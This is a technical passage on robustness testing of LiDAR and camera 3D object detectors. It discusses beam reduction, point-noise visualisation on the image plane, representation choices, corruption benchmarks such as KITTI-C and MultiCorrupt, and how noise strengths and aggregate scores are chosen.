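The commercial reason for testing with fewer beams is that scanners with fewer beams are cheaper. *Enabling 3D Object Detection with a Low-Resolution LiDAR* (2021) compares the 64-beam Velodyne HDL-64E with the 16-beam VLP-16, which costs about one eighteenth as much and uses 8 watts instead of 60. A person can barely make out the objects in a depth map from the 16-beam scanner.

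Deleting beams from a 64-beam scan does not reproduce a real 16-beam scan, because scanners also differ in where their beams point and how far they reach. RESOLVE's 128-beam and 64-beam scanners cover 45 degrees vertically, and its 16-beam scanner covers 30. If the beams are evenly spaced, the real 16-beam scanner has one every 2 degrees, while a wider scan thinned to 16 beams has one nearly every 3 degrees, so fewer beams hit each vehicle. The 16-beam scanner also has a longer rated range for surfaces that reflect at least 10 percent of the light, at 110 metres compared with 90.

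Ding, Song and colleagues compared real low-beam data with thinned data from a scanner with more beams. Thinned 16-beam data scored far below data from the real 16-beam scanner, as the difference in spacing would suggest. With 64 beams, however, the thinned data scored higher than the real data within 70 metres. The 64-beam and 128-beam scanners have the same rated range and field of view, so these cannot explain the result, but their different heights on the pole may. Thinned data can therefore make a cheaper scanner seem worse or better than it is, and testers cannot tell which without the real hardware.

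*LiDAR Distillation* corrects for part of this difference. It matches the density of the beams rather than their number, then thins the points along each ring to match the target scanner. For RESOLVE, 16 beams over 30 degrees have the same density as 24 beams over 45 degrees, so the program should keep 24 beams. This fixes the spacing but cannot add range that the original scanner did not have.

### Removing only a few points

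Pham, Yang and Yang (2025) report in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* that removing as few as two points can noticeably reduce detection. They tested five LIDAR-only detectors on the KITTI validation frames with errors that scanners make in normal use. To imitate the one false point in 10,000 that a scanner's manual allows for, they removed one point in 10,000, either from the whole sweep or only from the labelled objects.

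The effect appeared mainly in PointRCNN and in the detector from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. In these two, the number of detected objects changed by up to 2.5 percent, and the detected positions of up to 12.5 percent of objects moved by more than 10 centimetres along some axis. Pham and colleagues attribute this to a filter in both detectors that sums a confidence score over the points in a region and discards the region if the total is too low. Losing a single point can therefore push a borderline object below the limit.

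Some of the movement may come from general instability. In every other test in the study, including shifts of at most 2 centimetres to points on labelled objects, at least 13 percent of the objects Apollo detected also moved by more than 10 centimetres. Run-to-run variation explains little of the change in the number of detected objects, since PointRCNN's count varied by at most seven out of about 13,000 on identical input.

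Pham and colleagues also removed 60 percent of the points on each labelled object, which they estimate has roughly the effect of repainting a white car black. This changed the number of detected objects by 23.5 percent for PointRCNN, 20.8 percent for PointPillars, 20.1 percent for the Apollo detector, 15.0 percent for Voxel R-CNN and 9.8 percent for TED, which also uses depth information. They then retrained three of the detectors on one third clean and two thirds thinned frames. The retrained detectors found 6.5 to 10.8 percent more objects in the thinned data than before, but 4.4 to 5.1 percent fewer in the original data.

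By comparison, Ding, Kuang and colleagues' "beam missing" and "incomplete echo" corruptions hardly affected the fusion detectors they tested. At the heaviest of three severity levels, BEVFusion scored 66.8 and 67.0, against 68.5 on clean data. Halving the number of beams had lowered its score by 11.6 points. The cameras probably don't explain this difference, because they were also available in the beam reduction test, though they may make up for some of the missing points. Even the heaviest level may remove few beams. Detectors on nuScenes also usually merge several successive sweeps, so a corruption that affects only the latest sweep would leave many clean points. A score for "missing beams" is hard to interpret without the number of beams removed and the number of sweeps affected.

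## What a point cloud drawn on the image plane hides and reveals

Kim and Ghosh show each corrupted camera image beside the matching corrupted point cloud in a figure. They draw every LIDAR point at the pixel where the camera would see it and colour it by its distance from the sensor, "for easier visual comparison". A car therefore appears in the same place in both pictures. The method is common, and Geiger and colleagues supply a MATLAB script that does it for KITTI.

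Drawing a LIDAR point cloud on the image plane reduces each point's three coordinates to two and discards distance, where most of a LIDAR's random error lies.

### From metres to pixels

The projection takes two steps. The program first converts the point from the scanner's coordinates to the camera's, with a rotation *R* and a shift *t*:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ Z \end{pmatrix} = R \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ z \end{pmatrix} + t$$

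In the camera's coordinates, X points right, Y down and Z forward, so *R* mostly swaps axes: X is roughly −y, Y roughly −z and Z roughly x. The program then divides by the forward distance:

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c_u, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + c_v$$

Here *u* is the column and *v* the row, *f* is the focal length in pixels, and (*c<sub>u</sub>*, *c<sub>v</sub>*) is the pixel straight ahead of the camera. One of KITTI's calibration files, quoted in the robotics forum question *How to use the KITTI 3D object detection methods* (Padhy, 2019), has an *f* of 721.5, a *c<sub>u</sub>* of 609.6 and a *c<sub>v</sub>* of 172.9. The shift in the same file puts the scanner about 27 centimetres behind the reference camera and 8 centimetres above it.

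KITTI needs a second small rotation to align the image planes of its four cameras. For colour images, the program also adds 0.06 to X, because the reference camera is greyscale and the left colour camera sits 6 centimetres to its left. Without this offset, the dots shift by about 4 pixels at 10 metres.

With the full projection formula, a point 20 metres ahead of the scanner, 2 metres to the left and 1 metre below it lands at column 539, row 215. Ignoring the slight rotations between the sensors would put it 8 rows higher. The formula also returns plausible pixel coordinates for points behind the camera, where Z is negative, so the program has to discard those points first.

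### What the noise does to the picture

For small errors ΔX and ΔZ in a point's position, the column changes by about

$$\Delta u \approx \frac{f\,\Delta X}{Z} - \frac{(u - c_u)\,\Delta Z}{Z}$$

and the row changes in the same way. A sideways shift of 15 centimetres, the sigma of Kim and Ghosh's noise, moves a dot 11 pixels at 10 metres, 5 pixels at 20 metres and 2 pixels at 50.

If the point instead moves along the camera's line of sight, the two terms cancel and the dot stays where it was. The scanner's line of sight differs slightly because the sensors sit apart, but shifting a point 10 metres away by 15 centimetres along it moves the dot by less than half a pixel, even at the edge of the image.

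Colouring the points by distance does not make small range errors easy to see. If a colour scale covers 0 to 80 metres in 256 steps, each step is about 31 centimetres, so a 15-centimetre error changes the colour by about half a step. A one-metre error changes it by about three steps, which few readers would notice.

Range noise is therefore almost invisible in such a figure. The picture would look clean even with the 12-centimetre range noise that lowered detectors' AP by nearly 20 points in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*. Noise in x, y and z is visible, but only through its two sideways components.

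The picture also misleadingly makes noise look worse on nearby objects than on distant ones. Noise scatters the outline of a car 10 metres away by 11 pixels and that of a car 50 metres away by 2. But the noise is about 9 percent of the car's width in both cases, and the distant car has fewer points to average it out.

### What else the picture leaves out

A KITTI colour image is 1,242 pixels wide, which at this focal length covers about 81 degrees of the scanner's full circle. Nearly a third of the beams also point so steeply downwards that they meet the road below the bottom edge of the image, so roughly one point in six appears in the picture. This matters little on KITTI, because the annotators labelled only what the camera could see and detectors such as *BirdNet+* (2020) discard the other points. But nuScenes has labels all around the car, so one camera's picture leaves out most of the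 labelled scene.

Some points that fall inside the frame land on the wrong object. The scanner sits higher than the camera, so its beams can pass over a car's roof and hit a wall that the car hides from the camera. If the car is 10 metres away and the wall 50, wall points appear up to 5 pixels below the roofline, as if they belonged to the car. The scanner also sits behind the camera, which misplaces points in a similar way at the sides of objects. For an object 30 degrees off centre, with the object and background at the same distances as the car and wall, the band of misplaced points is about 9 pixels wide.

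*Unsupervised confidence for LiDAR depth maps and applications* (2022) shows points from a distant wall overlapping a cyclist in a KITTI image, and notes that the effect does not depend on how accurate the sensor is. *RePLAy* (2024) proves that an image drawn from the scanner's own position has no such overlaps, because each laser direction then has its own place in the image.

Even a clean projection contains errors that a reader could mistake for corruption. *Semi-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency Using Deep Neural Network* (2019) compared raw projected KITTI points with a version that other researchers had filtered using several frames and both cameras. Only 54.89 percent of the raw points had a counterpart in the filtered version, and even those points differed from their counterparts by a large margin. A figure of a corrupted cloud should therefore include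 the clean projection for comparison.

Filters can remove the misplaced points. *A Surface Geometry Model for LiDAR Depth Completion* (2021) detects points that are farther away than their neighbours in the image and that lie where the dots are denser because two surfaces overlap. Random noise also reorders neighbouring points and bunches them together, so such a filter would probably delete some of the damage that should stay visible. It is safer to run the filter on the clean cloud and then remove the same points from the damaged copy.

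If the program draws points in file order, a far point can cover a near one, so it should draw the farthest points first. Large dots can also hide a missing beam. Neighbouring rings are about 5 pixels apart in the image at any distance, because the camera is so close to the scanner, so dots 11 pixels wide would completely cover the gap left by one missing beam. *Deterministic Guided LiDAR Depth Map Completion* (2021) lists rounding to whole pixels among the sources of error in depth maps, but it matters less here because half a pixel is 3.5 centimetres at 50 metres.

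### What the picture shows well

Beam reduction is easy to see. Keeping 16 of 64 beams widens the gaps between rings from 5 pixels to 21, so the scene turns into stripes. Comparing the stripes with a camera image that keeps one row in four also makes it obvious how unequal the two downsampling tests are.

The picture is also a good way to check whether the camera and LIDAR are aligned. Independent noise scatters the dots around an outline in all directions, whereas a calibration error moves them together, so the edges of cars and poles in the point cloud sit to one side of the same edges in the image. How the shift changes with distance hints at the cause. A rotation of one degree shifts dots near the centre by about 13 pixels at every distance, but a sideways error of 10 centimetres shifts them by 7 pixels at 10 metres and 1.4 pixels at 50 metres.

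In *S2R-Bench*, a dataset of real sensor faults, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) overlay the labelled boxes and the points from the LIDAR and two radars on the camera image to show that the calibration is right. Geiger and colleagues used a similar correspondence to calibrate KITTI, matching 50 hand-picked pairs of points between the scanner and the camera. They added a comparison with stereo depth and recalibrated after each day's recording.

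The car's motion can also misalign the points with the image, even when the calibration is correct. The scanner triggers the camera as it faces forward, so it measures points at the edges of the image about 11 milliseconds before or after the camera takes the picture. At 50 kilometres an hour, the recording car travels 15 centimetres in that time. Unless the program corrects for this with KITTI's timestamps, the points on a parked car 10 metres ahead at the edge of the picture will be off by about 9 pixels in clean data.

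### The same car in four views

A bird's-eye view drops height. A *range image* keeps the scanner's layout, with one row per beam, one column per horizontal direction, and the measured distance as the value in each cell. To build one from a list of points, the program computes each point's horizontal and vertical angles and divides them by the angular size of a cell to get the column and row. Detectors use this form because projecting the points onto a flat image plane leaves the result too sparse, according to a 2024 survey by Song and colleagues.

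The table compares the views for a car 20 metres ahead, seen from behind. About 240 points fall on its back, in ten rings of 24. The sizes follow from the geometry above. The range image has 64 rows and 2,048 columns, and both kinds of noise have a sigma of 15 centimetres.

| View | Clean | Noise in x, y and z | Range noise | 16 of 64 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image plane | block of dots, 58 by 54 pixels | outline frayed by about 5 pixels | looks clean | two or three stripes |
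| Bird's-eye view | line 1.6 m wide | band about 60 cm thick with frayed ends | band about 60 cm thick with sharp ends | same line, fewer dots |
| Range image | block of 10 rows by 26 columns, nearly equal values | points scattered into neighbouring cells | full block, uneven values | seven or eight rows empty |
| 3D view from the side | ten dots in an upright line | shapeless cloud | ten level dashes, about 60 cm long | two or three dots |

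The bird's-eye view shows range noise clearly but almost completely hides beam reduction, because a vertical surface seen from above is a line that a single ring can draw. The image plane shows beam reduction clearly but almost completely hides range noise. An interactive 3D viewer shows both if the user turns the scene, but a printed 3D view is flat and hides differences along its viewing direction. In a paper, an image-plane picture and a bird's-eye view side by side cover all three directions.

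### Checking the damage with numbers

Software that creates the damage also has the clean data, so a tester can measure the damage directly. Adding noise does not change the order of the points, so the program can subtract each clean point $p_i$ from its damaged copy $\tilde{p}_i$ and split the difference into a part along the beam and a part across it:

$$a_i = (\tilde{p}_i - p_i)\cdot\frac{p_i}{\lVert p_i \rVert}, \qquad b_i = \sqrt{\lVert \tilde{p}_i - p_i \rVert^2 - a_i^2}$$

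The positions are relative to the scanner. These range residuals show whether the code worked as intended, including whether sigma was in metres. The table gives the expected results for the same car.

| Check | Noise in x, y and z | Range noise | 16 of 64 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along the beam (root mean square) | 15 cm | 15 cm | 0 |
| Shift across the beam (root mean square) | 21 cm | 0 | 0 |
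| Average distance to the nearest clean point | about 13 cm | about 12 cm | 0 |
| Points left on the car | 240 | 240 | about 60 |
| Added spread in the height of the road at 20 m | 15 cm | 1.3 cm | 0 |

The distance to the nearest clean point is a weak measure here, though it is popular because it works even when the order of the points is lost. A point that slides across a surface usually ends up close to another clean point, so the measure is nearly the same for the two kinds of noise, even though noise in x, y and z moves points twice as far on average. It is also zero for any downsampling, since every remaining point is itself a clean point. The distance from each clean point to the nearest remaining one does detect downsampling, and is about 15 centimetres on the back of the car.

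If a program counts the points inside each labelled box, noise appears to delete points because it moves some of them out of the box. For example, if a box extends 5 centimetres beyond the back of a car, noise with a sigma of 15 centimetres pushes more than a third of the points on that surface outside it. It is better to record which points belong to the car in the clean cloud and follow those.

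A histogram of the points' vertical angles is a good check on beam reduction. A clean KITTI sweep has 64 peaks, and one thinned to 16 beams should have 16 peaks spread over the same range. If the program mistakenly keeps 16 neighbouring beams, the peaks will be bunched together. Range noise does not change the peaks, but noise in x, y and z merges them for nearby objects.

### When the projection is the model's input

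Many models project the points before processing them, and the type of projection influences which corruptions affect the model. Kim and Ghosh's figure shows the damaged points on the image plane, but their detector takes a bird's-eye view as input.

BirdNet+, a simple example of a bird's-eye detector, divides the ground into cells 5 centimetres square and records the height of the highest point, the average reflectance and the density of points in each. The back of the example car fills a line of 32 cells with seven or eight points in each. Noise with a sigma of 15 centimetres, or three cells, spreads the same points over several hundred cells, with less than one point in each on average. Beam reduction leaves the line whole but cuts the density to a quarter. It also lowers the recorded height of the car by about 22 centimetres on average, because the highest remaining ring is up to three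 rings below the original top ring.

*LaserNet* (2019) calls range images the native form of LIDAR data and points out that converting them to a point cloud can lose information about how the scanner captured the scene. For example, an empty cell marks a direction in which the laser got no return, which a list of points doesn't record. *RangeDet* (2021) argues that a range image "misses no information". That is true of the original scan, but not after someone adds noise in x, y and z. At 20 metres, Kim and Ghosh's noise moves points by about one row and more than two columns. Several points then land in the same cell, which can hold only one, and about a third of the points closer than 20 metres would disappear.

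Range-image models still did best in a direct comparison under this kind of noise. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested networks that label every point with a class such as road, car or person. They trained the networks on clean data from SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for each point, then added Gaussian noise to the coordinates of some of the test points. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted and true points match in each class, averaged over the classes. The table gives the share of its clean score that each of three networks kept.

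| Network | Input | Clean mIoU | 20% of points moved | 50% of points moved | 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalsaNext | range image | 55.8 | 96% | 77% | 58% |
| KPConv | points | 63.5 | 40% | 18% | 69% |
| MinkowskiNet | voxels | 66.3 | 49% | 26% | 76% |

SalsaNext had the lowest score without noise but by far the highest with it. When a fifth of the points had moved, its mIoU was 53.7, against 32.3 for MinkowskiNet and 25.6 for KPConv. Yan and colleagues explain that the noise changes the range image only slightly. A displaced point usually lands in a neighbouring cell, where the distance is similar, while in 3D it floats off the surface and disrupts any network that relies on local shape. With only 16 beams the order reverses, because three quarters of the rows in the range image are empty.

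Yan and colleagues did not score the displaced points, so the noise results measure how well the networks labelled the undisturbed points around them. The strength of the noise is also ambiguous. The study's list of corruptions gives the setting used here as a sigma of 0.1, but its table of results labels the same number as sigma squared, which would make sigma 32 centimetres instead of 10. On a second dataset, SemanticPOSS, the gap between range images and voxels nearly disappeared. Averaged over three noise levels, the range-image network SalsaNext kept 98 percent of its score and the voxel network MinkowskiNet kept 96 percent.

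*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) moved every point instead of a fifth of them and called the corruption "motion blur". The sigmas were 20 to 30 centimetres on SemanticKITTI and 20 to 40 on nuScenes. The table gives the share of its clean mIoU that each network kept, averaged over three severities.

| Network | Input | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CENet | range image | 84% | 80% |
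| FIDNet | range image | 69% | 69% |
| PolarNet | bird's-eye view in rings and sectors | 72% | 62% |
| MinkUNet-18 | cubic voxels | 52% | 97% |
| Cylinder3D | wedge-shaped voxels | 83% | 55% |

The range-image networks behaved similarly on both datasets, while the voxel networks swapped places. MinkUNet went from worst to best even though the noise on nuScenes was stronger. Kong and colleagues suggest, for detectors, that training on sparser scans makes a model more tolerant of local noise, which would help on nuScenes with its 32 beams. They also found that larger voxels help labelling networks under this noise. Neither point explains why Cylinder3D got worse. Their conclusion that range images are less robust than voxels under almost every corruption does not fit their own SemanticKITTI results for coordinate noise.

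The representation made little difference in their detection tests. With sigmas of 4 to 10 centimetres on KITTI, seven LIDAR-only detectors kept between 70 and 75 percent of their clean mean AP. PointPillars, with its large cells, kept 71 percent and the voxel-based SECOND kept 72. Dong and colleagues found a big advantage for PointPillars under similar noise, but these results weaken the case that large cells explain it. So does Kong and colleagues' finding that smaller voxels made detectors more robust to every corruption they tried. Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over classes, since Dong and colleagues' large gap was for cars alone.

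*Robo3D* includes no detectors that work on range images, so it remains unclear whether the advantage seen in point labelling carries over to detection. This matters more in practice now that *What Matters in Range View 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports range-image detectors that compete with strong voxel-based ones on clean data. Song and colleagues caution that such detectors are more sensitive to occlusion and to changes in objects' apparent size.

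Some fusion detectors project each LIDAR point into the camera image and attach the image network's features at that pixel to the point. For these detectors, the sideways scatter visible in Kim and Ghosh's figure directly causes errors. With a sigma of 15 centimetres, about 15 percent of the points on the back of a car would pick up image features from the road or background, as would nearly 30 percent of those on a pedestrian half a metre wide. These shares are the same at every distance, because the scatter and the object shrink together in the image. Range noise of the same strength leaves almost every point on its original pixel, so the detector attaches the right image features to points at slightly wrong distances.

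## Choosing corruption types and strengths

Much of a corruption test's result depends on which corruptions the designer includes, how strong the designer makes them and how the designer averages the scores.

### How test suites pick their corruptions

Most test suites choose corruptions by their cause. Hendrycks and Dietterich group the 15 types in ImageNet-C into noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the test images. They argue that the types are varied enough that improvement across all of them indicates general robustness.

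Dong and colleagues applied the idea to driving with 27 corruption types: 4 for weather, 10 for sensors, 3 for motion, 8 for objects and 2 for alignment between the sensors. KITTI-C includes only 24 of them because KITTI has labels only in front of the car, which rules out a test that narrows the scanner's field of view, and lacks the position and time data that two others need. Three types add Gaussian noise, one to image pixels, one to all LIDAR points and one to the points of labelled objects. The suite downsamples only by randomly removing LIDAR points, from the whole scene or from objects. It does not include beam reduction or image downsampling.

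KITTI-C's final score weights all corruption types equally, so it depends on how many types each group contains. Nine of the 24 types are Gaussian, uniform or impulse noise. PV-RCNN, a LIDAR-only detector, averages 65.8 over the four weather types and 78.4 over the six faults that affect only the LIDAR sensor. Focals Conv, a fusion detector, averages 50.4 and 83.6 on the same groups. Their overall scores are close, at 72.59 and 71.87, so a few more kinds of sensor noise in the suite would have reversed the ranking. However, Dong and colleagues average 19 types for LIDAR-only detectors and 24 for fusion detectors, and they warn against comparing the two scores directly.

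Other researchers work from a list of faults. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight camera faults, such as mud on the lens and flare, and five LIDAR faults, such as a blocked wedge of the view. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tests image classifiers that base each decision on human-readable concepts. It adds six sensor and transmission faults that ImageNet-C lacks, including dead pixels and lost scan lines. Losing scan lines is the fault most similar to row deletion, but it removes only a quarter of the lines even at severity 5, whereas Kim and Ghosh delete three quarters of the rows.

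A third approach is to collect candidates and filter them. Mu and Gilmer (2019) did this for *MNIST-C*, a corrupted version of MNIST, which is a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They started with 31 corruptions and kept 15, looking for types that lower networks' accuracy, leave the digit readable to a person, could plausibly occur and do not duplicate one another. They gave each type a single strength and inspected the images by eye. The 15 include shot noise and impulse noise but not pixelation.

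Selecting corruptions by how much they reduce accuracy biases a suite toward those that harm the networks used for the selection. MNIST-C used ordinary convolutional networks, but they did not perform worst on it. A simple one averaged 91.2 percent, down from 99.2 percent on clean digits, while five networks from earlier work on adversarial attacks averaged between 77.6 and 82.5 percent.

*MultiCorrupt* applies ten corruption types to nuScenes at three severity levels. Its "motion blur" adds Gaussian jitter to the LIDAR points with a sigma of 0.06, 0.10 or 0.13, presumably in metres, and its "darkness" adds noise to the images, though no type is called Gaussian noise. *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reuses several of these settings and adds six combinations of a camera failure with a simultaneous LIDAR fault.

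| Suite | Types and levels | Gaussian noise | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 15 types, 5 levels | a type of its own, under noise | pixelation, under digital effects |
| KITTI-C | 24 of 27 types, 5 levels | pixels, all points, object points | random loss of points |
| MNIST-C | 15 types, 1 level | none, but shot and impulse noise | none |
| MultiCorrupt | 10 types, 3 levels | inside "motion blur" and "darkness" | 16, 8 or 4 of 32 beams kept; 70 to 90% of points dropped |
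| MSC-Bench | 16 types, 3 levels | inside "motion blur" | 8, 16 or 20 of 32 beams dropped; incomplete echoes |

Benchmarks with similar settings may still test detectors differently. MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench have four detectors in common, so their results can be compared. The table gives the share of its clean nuScenes detection score that each detector kept, averaged over the three levels. This score combines mean AP with errors in size, heading and other properties.

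| Detector | Motion blur, MultiCorrupt | Motion blur, MSC-Bench | Fewer beams, MultiCorrupt (16, 8, 4 left) | Fewer beams, MSC-Bench (24, 16, 12 left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 84% | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| SparseFusion | 85% | 82% | 69% | 41% |
| TransFusion | 83% | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| DeepInteraction | 83% | 88% | 66% | 45% |

The motion blur results agree to within five points, as expected with identical settings. In the beam tests, MSC-Bench keeps more beams at every level, yet it lowers the detectors' scores far more. The two programs may keep different beams, or one may thin only the latest sweep while the other also thins the earlier sweeps that detectors merge with it. The table omits BEVFusion because its MSC-Bench scores for LIDAR faults are almost identical with and without an added camera failure, which suggests an error in the test.

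### Matching strength across sensors

Image noise is measured in brightness levels and point cloud noise in metres, so there is no obvious way to match their strengths. Kim and Ghosh call setting equal levels "nontrivial". Anyone who claims that a fusion detector is less robust to noise in one sensor than in the other still needs a rule for matching noise levels, but published comparisons often give none.

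Ding and colleagues report that heavy corruption of LIDAR data hurt every detector they tested more than heavy corruption of images did. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an advantage of 8.4 points of mean AP under camera noise and 4.5 under LIDAR noise, and infers that LIDAR makes up for damaged images better than images make up for damaged LIDAR data. These figures appear to be gains over an earlier fusion detector, so they are weak evidence of how much each kind of noise lowers accuracy.

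Suppose a tester adds noise with a sigma of 20 pixel values to the images, which is about severity 1 in ImageNet-C. The table lists the equivalent LIDAR noise under four rules. It assumes a scanner range of 80 metres, a standard deviation of 60 for the image's pixel values and 15 metres for the points' coordinates, and a measured error of 2 pixel values for the camera and 2 centimetres for the scanner.

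| Rule | Equal LIDAR sigma |
|---|---|
| Same fraction of the signal range | 6.3 m, or 1.6 cm with Kim and Ghosh's scale of 0.2 |
| Same signal-to-noise ratio | 5 m for the whole scene, or 15 cm for the width of a car |
| Same loss of accuracy in single-sensor detectors | depends on the detectors |
| Same multiple of the sensor's measured error | 20 cm |

Setting noise to the same fraction of each sensor's range requires no model or measurements. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, but LIDAR coordinates have no comparable limits. Kim and Ghosh's formula resembles this rule because it multiplies a scale for each sensor by 0.75, but their LIDAR scale of 0.2 is not the range of any coordinate.

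The rule suits missing data better. Tao and colleagues give every pixel or grid cell a damage value from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed) and define severity as the average of these values, so 30 percent severity is defined the same way for both sensors. Equal fractions can still remove unequal amounts of information, for example when a program keeps one in four image rows and one in four LIDAR beams.

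The signal-to-noise ratio compares the spread of the signal with the spread of the noise:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}\ \text{decibels}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is a standard engineering measure that accounts for noise doing more harm to a faint signal. For a point cloud, the tester has to decide what counts as the signal. A ratio that allows only centimetres of noise when measured against the shape of a car allows several metres when measured against the layout of the whole street, which would scatter every car beyond recognition.

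The signal-to-noise ratio is also a poor predictor of harm, even within one sensor. Zhang and colleagues measured ten image corruptions on ImageNet by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which uses the largest possible pixel value in place of the spread of the signal. They tuned their own corruptions to run from about 25 decibels at severity 1 to between 12 and 14 at severity 5. One of their classifiers, which got 70 percent of clean images right, scored 54 percent under Gaussian noise (severity 1) but 24 percent under JPEG compression (severity 5), though both measured about 24.5 decibels. Under fog at severity 1, which measured only 14.4 decibels, it scored 56 percent. Zhang and colleagues caution that the same severity level is not equally difficult across corruption types.

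A tester can match corruption strengths across the two sensors by loss of accuracy, which avoids comparing units. The tester takes a camera-only detector and a LIDAR-only detector, raises the noise on each until it loses a set share of its clean score, such as 20 percent, and then applies those two strengths to the fusion detector. This works for any pair of corruptions, including row deletion and beam reduction, but the result depends on the two reference detectors. In Dong and colleagues' nuScenes tests, Gaussian noise on the images lowered the mean AP of four camera-only detectors by 57 to 83 percent, while Gaussian noise on the points lowered that of three LIDAR-only detectors by 16 to 30 percent. The method hardly works on KITTI, because their camera-only detectors have an AP of 7 to 11 for cars on clean images.

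Corruption strength has the clearest physical meaning when expressed as a multiple of the sensor's own error, because the multiple shows how far the device is from its normal performance. By this measure, Kim and Ghosh's two noise tests are badly matched. Their LIDAR noise is 7.5 times the scanner's rated error, and their image noise is about 95 times a camera error of 2 levels. The camera figure is less reliable because a camera's noise changes with the light and its settings. Equal multiples are also not equally likely across sensors, since a tenfold increase in error probably means a scanner is broken but may only mean a camera is working at night.

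I would set corruption strengths by equal loss when testing which sensor a detector depends on, and by multiples of measured error when testing how much wear or darkness it can tolerate. Under either rule, the choice of strengths can still skew the results.

The method of setting noise strength can change which sensor looks weaker. Suppose a fusion detector loses one point of AP for every 10 levels of image noise and one for every 2 centimetres of point noise. At 20 percent of Kim and Ghosh's scales, the noise is 51 levels and 4 centimetres. The detector loses 5.1 points to camera noise and 2 to LIDAR noise, so the camera side looks weaker. At five times the measured error, the noise is 10 levels and 10 centimetres. The losses are then 1 point and 5 points, so the LIDAR side looks weaker.

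The choice of noise strengths can change which sensor makes a fusion detector seem more vulnerable. In Dong and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise on the images cut the mean AP of the fusion detector FUTR3D from 64.17 to 54.96, a loss of 14 percent, while Gaussian noise on the points at the same severity levels cut it to 58.94, a loss of 8 percent. The same image noise reduced the mean AP of the camera-only BEVFormer by 64 percent, while the same point noise reduced that of the LIDAR-only CenterPoint by 23 percent. If the tester weakened the image noise until BEVFormer also lost 23 percent, and FUTR3D's loss shrank in proportion, FUTR3D would lose only about 5 percent to image noise, less than it lost to point noise.

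Detectors can be compared under the same noise without a rule for matching image and LIDAR corruption strengths. Image noise that lowered FUTR3D's score by 14 percent lowered TransFusion's by 3 percent, so FUTR3D tolerates that noise less well regardless of how the LIDAR test is scaled. Kim and Ghosh's minAP does depend on how the strengths are matched, because it is the lower of a detector's two scores, one with only the images corrupted and one with only the LIDAR corrupted.

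### Turning many tests into one score

Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier *f* under corruption *c* at severity *s*, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition. ResNet-50 averages 76.7, with 80 for Gaussian noise, 77 for pixelation, 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted glass.

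Dividing a network's error rate by AlexNet's gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. If a network makes 10 more errors per hundred images on a corruption where AlexNet's error rate is 50 percent, its corruption error rises by 20 points. Where AlexNet's error rate is 90 percent, the same 10 errors add only 11 points. The score also depends on AlexNet's particular strengths and weaknesses. SqueezeNet, a compact network with slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, scores 134 on JPEG compression, but the ratio alone cannot show whether SqueezeNet handles it unusually badly or AlexNet handles it unusually well.

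A second version subtracts each network's clean error first, so that it compares only the extra errors that the damage causes:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

KITTI-C uses no baseline. Its main score is the mean AP under corruption, and its "relative corruption error" is the share of its clean AP that a detector loses. This differs from the relative score in ImageNet-C, despite the similar name. MultiCorrupt's "resistance ability" and MSC-Bench's "resilience score" are instead the share of the clean score that remains under corruption.

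The mean and the relative drop can rank two detectors in opposite orders, as these invented ones show.

| | Clean AP | Mean AP under corruption | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90 | 63 | 27 | 30% |
| Detector B | 70 | 60 | 10 | 14% |

Detector A is the better choice for a car that has to drive in those conditions, because it still finds more objects. Detector B keeps a larger share of its clean score, which matters to someone studying whether a design or training method resists corruption. But a small relative drop can also mean that a detector scored poorly on clean data. A detector that scored 5 on every test, clean or corrupted, would have a relative drop of zero.

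Ranking models by their score under corruption can give a different order than ranking them by relative drop. On KITTI-C, PV-RCNN has a higher mean AP under corruption than SECOND (72.59 to 70.45) but a slightly larger relative drop (13.99 percent to 13.65 percent). The disagreement is larger in Hao and colleagues' tests of four systems that draw road maps from sensor data. MapTR kept the largest share of its clean score, 55.9 percent, and HIMap kept the smallest, 50.3 percent. But HIMap still averaged about 37 under corruption, compared with about 35 for MapTR, because its clean score was higher (74.3 to 62.5).

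Papers also average over different subsets of corruption types, which makes their averages hard to compare. MambaFusion describes the nuScenes version of Dong and colleagues' suite as having 20 types in four categories, but the original has 27 in five. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses five of MultiCorrupt's ten types, including beam reduction. Leaving out a type on which every detector does badly raises all their averages, and helps the detector that did worst on it the most.

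### The mildest and the harshest levels

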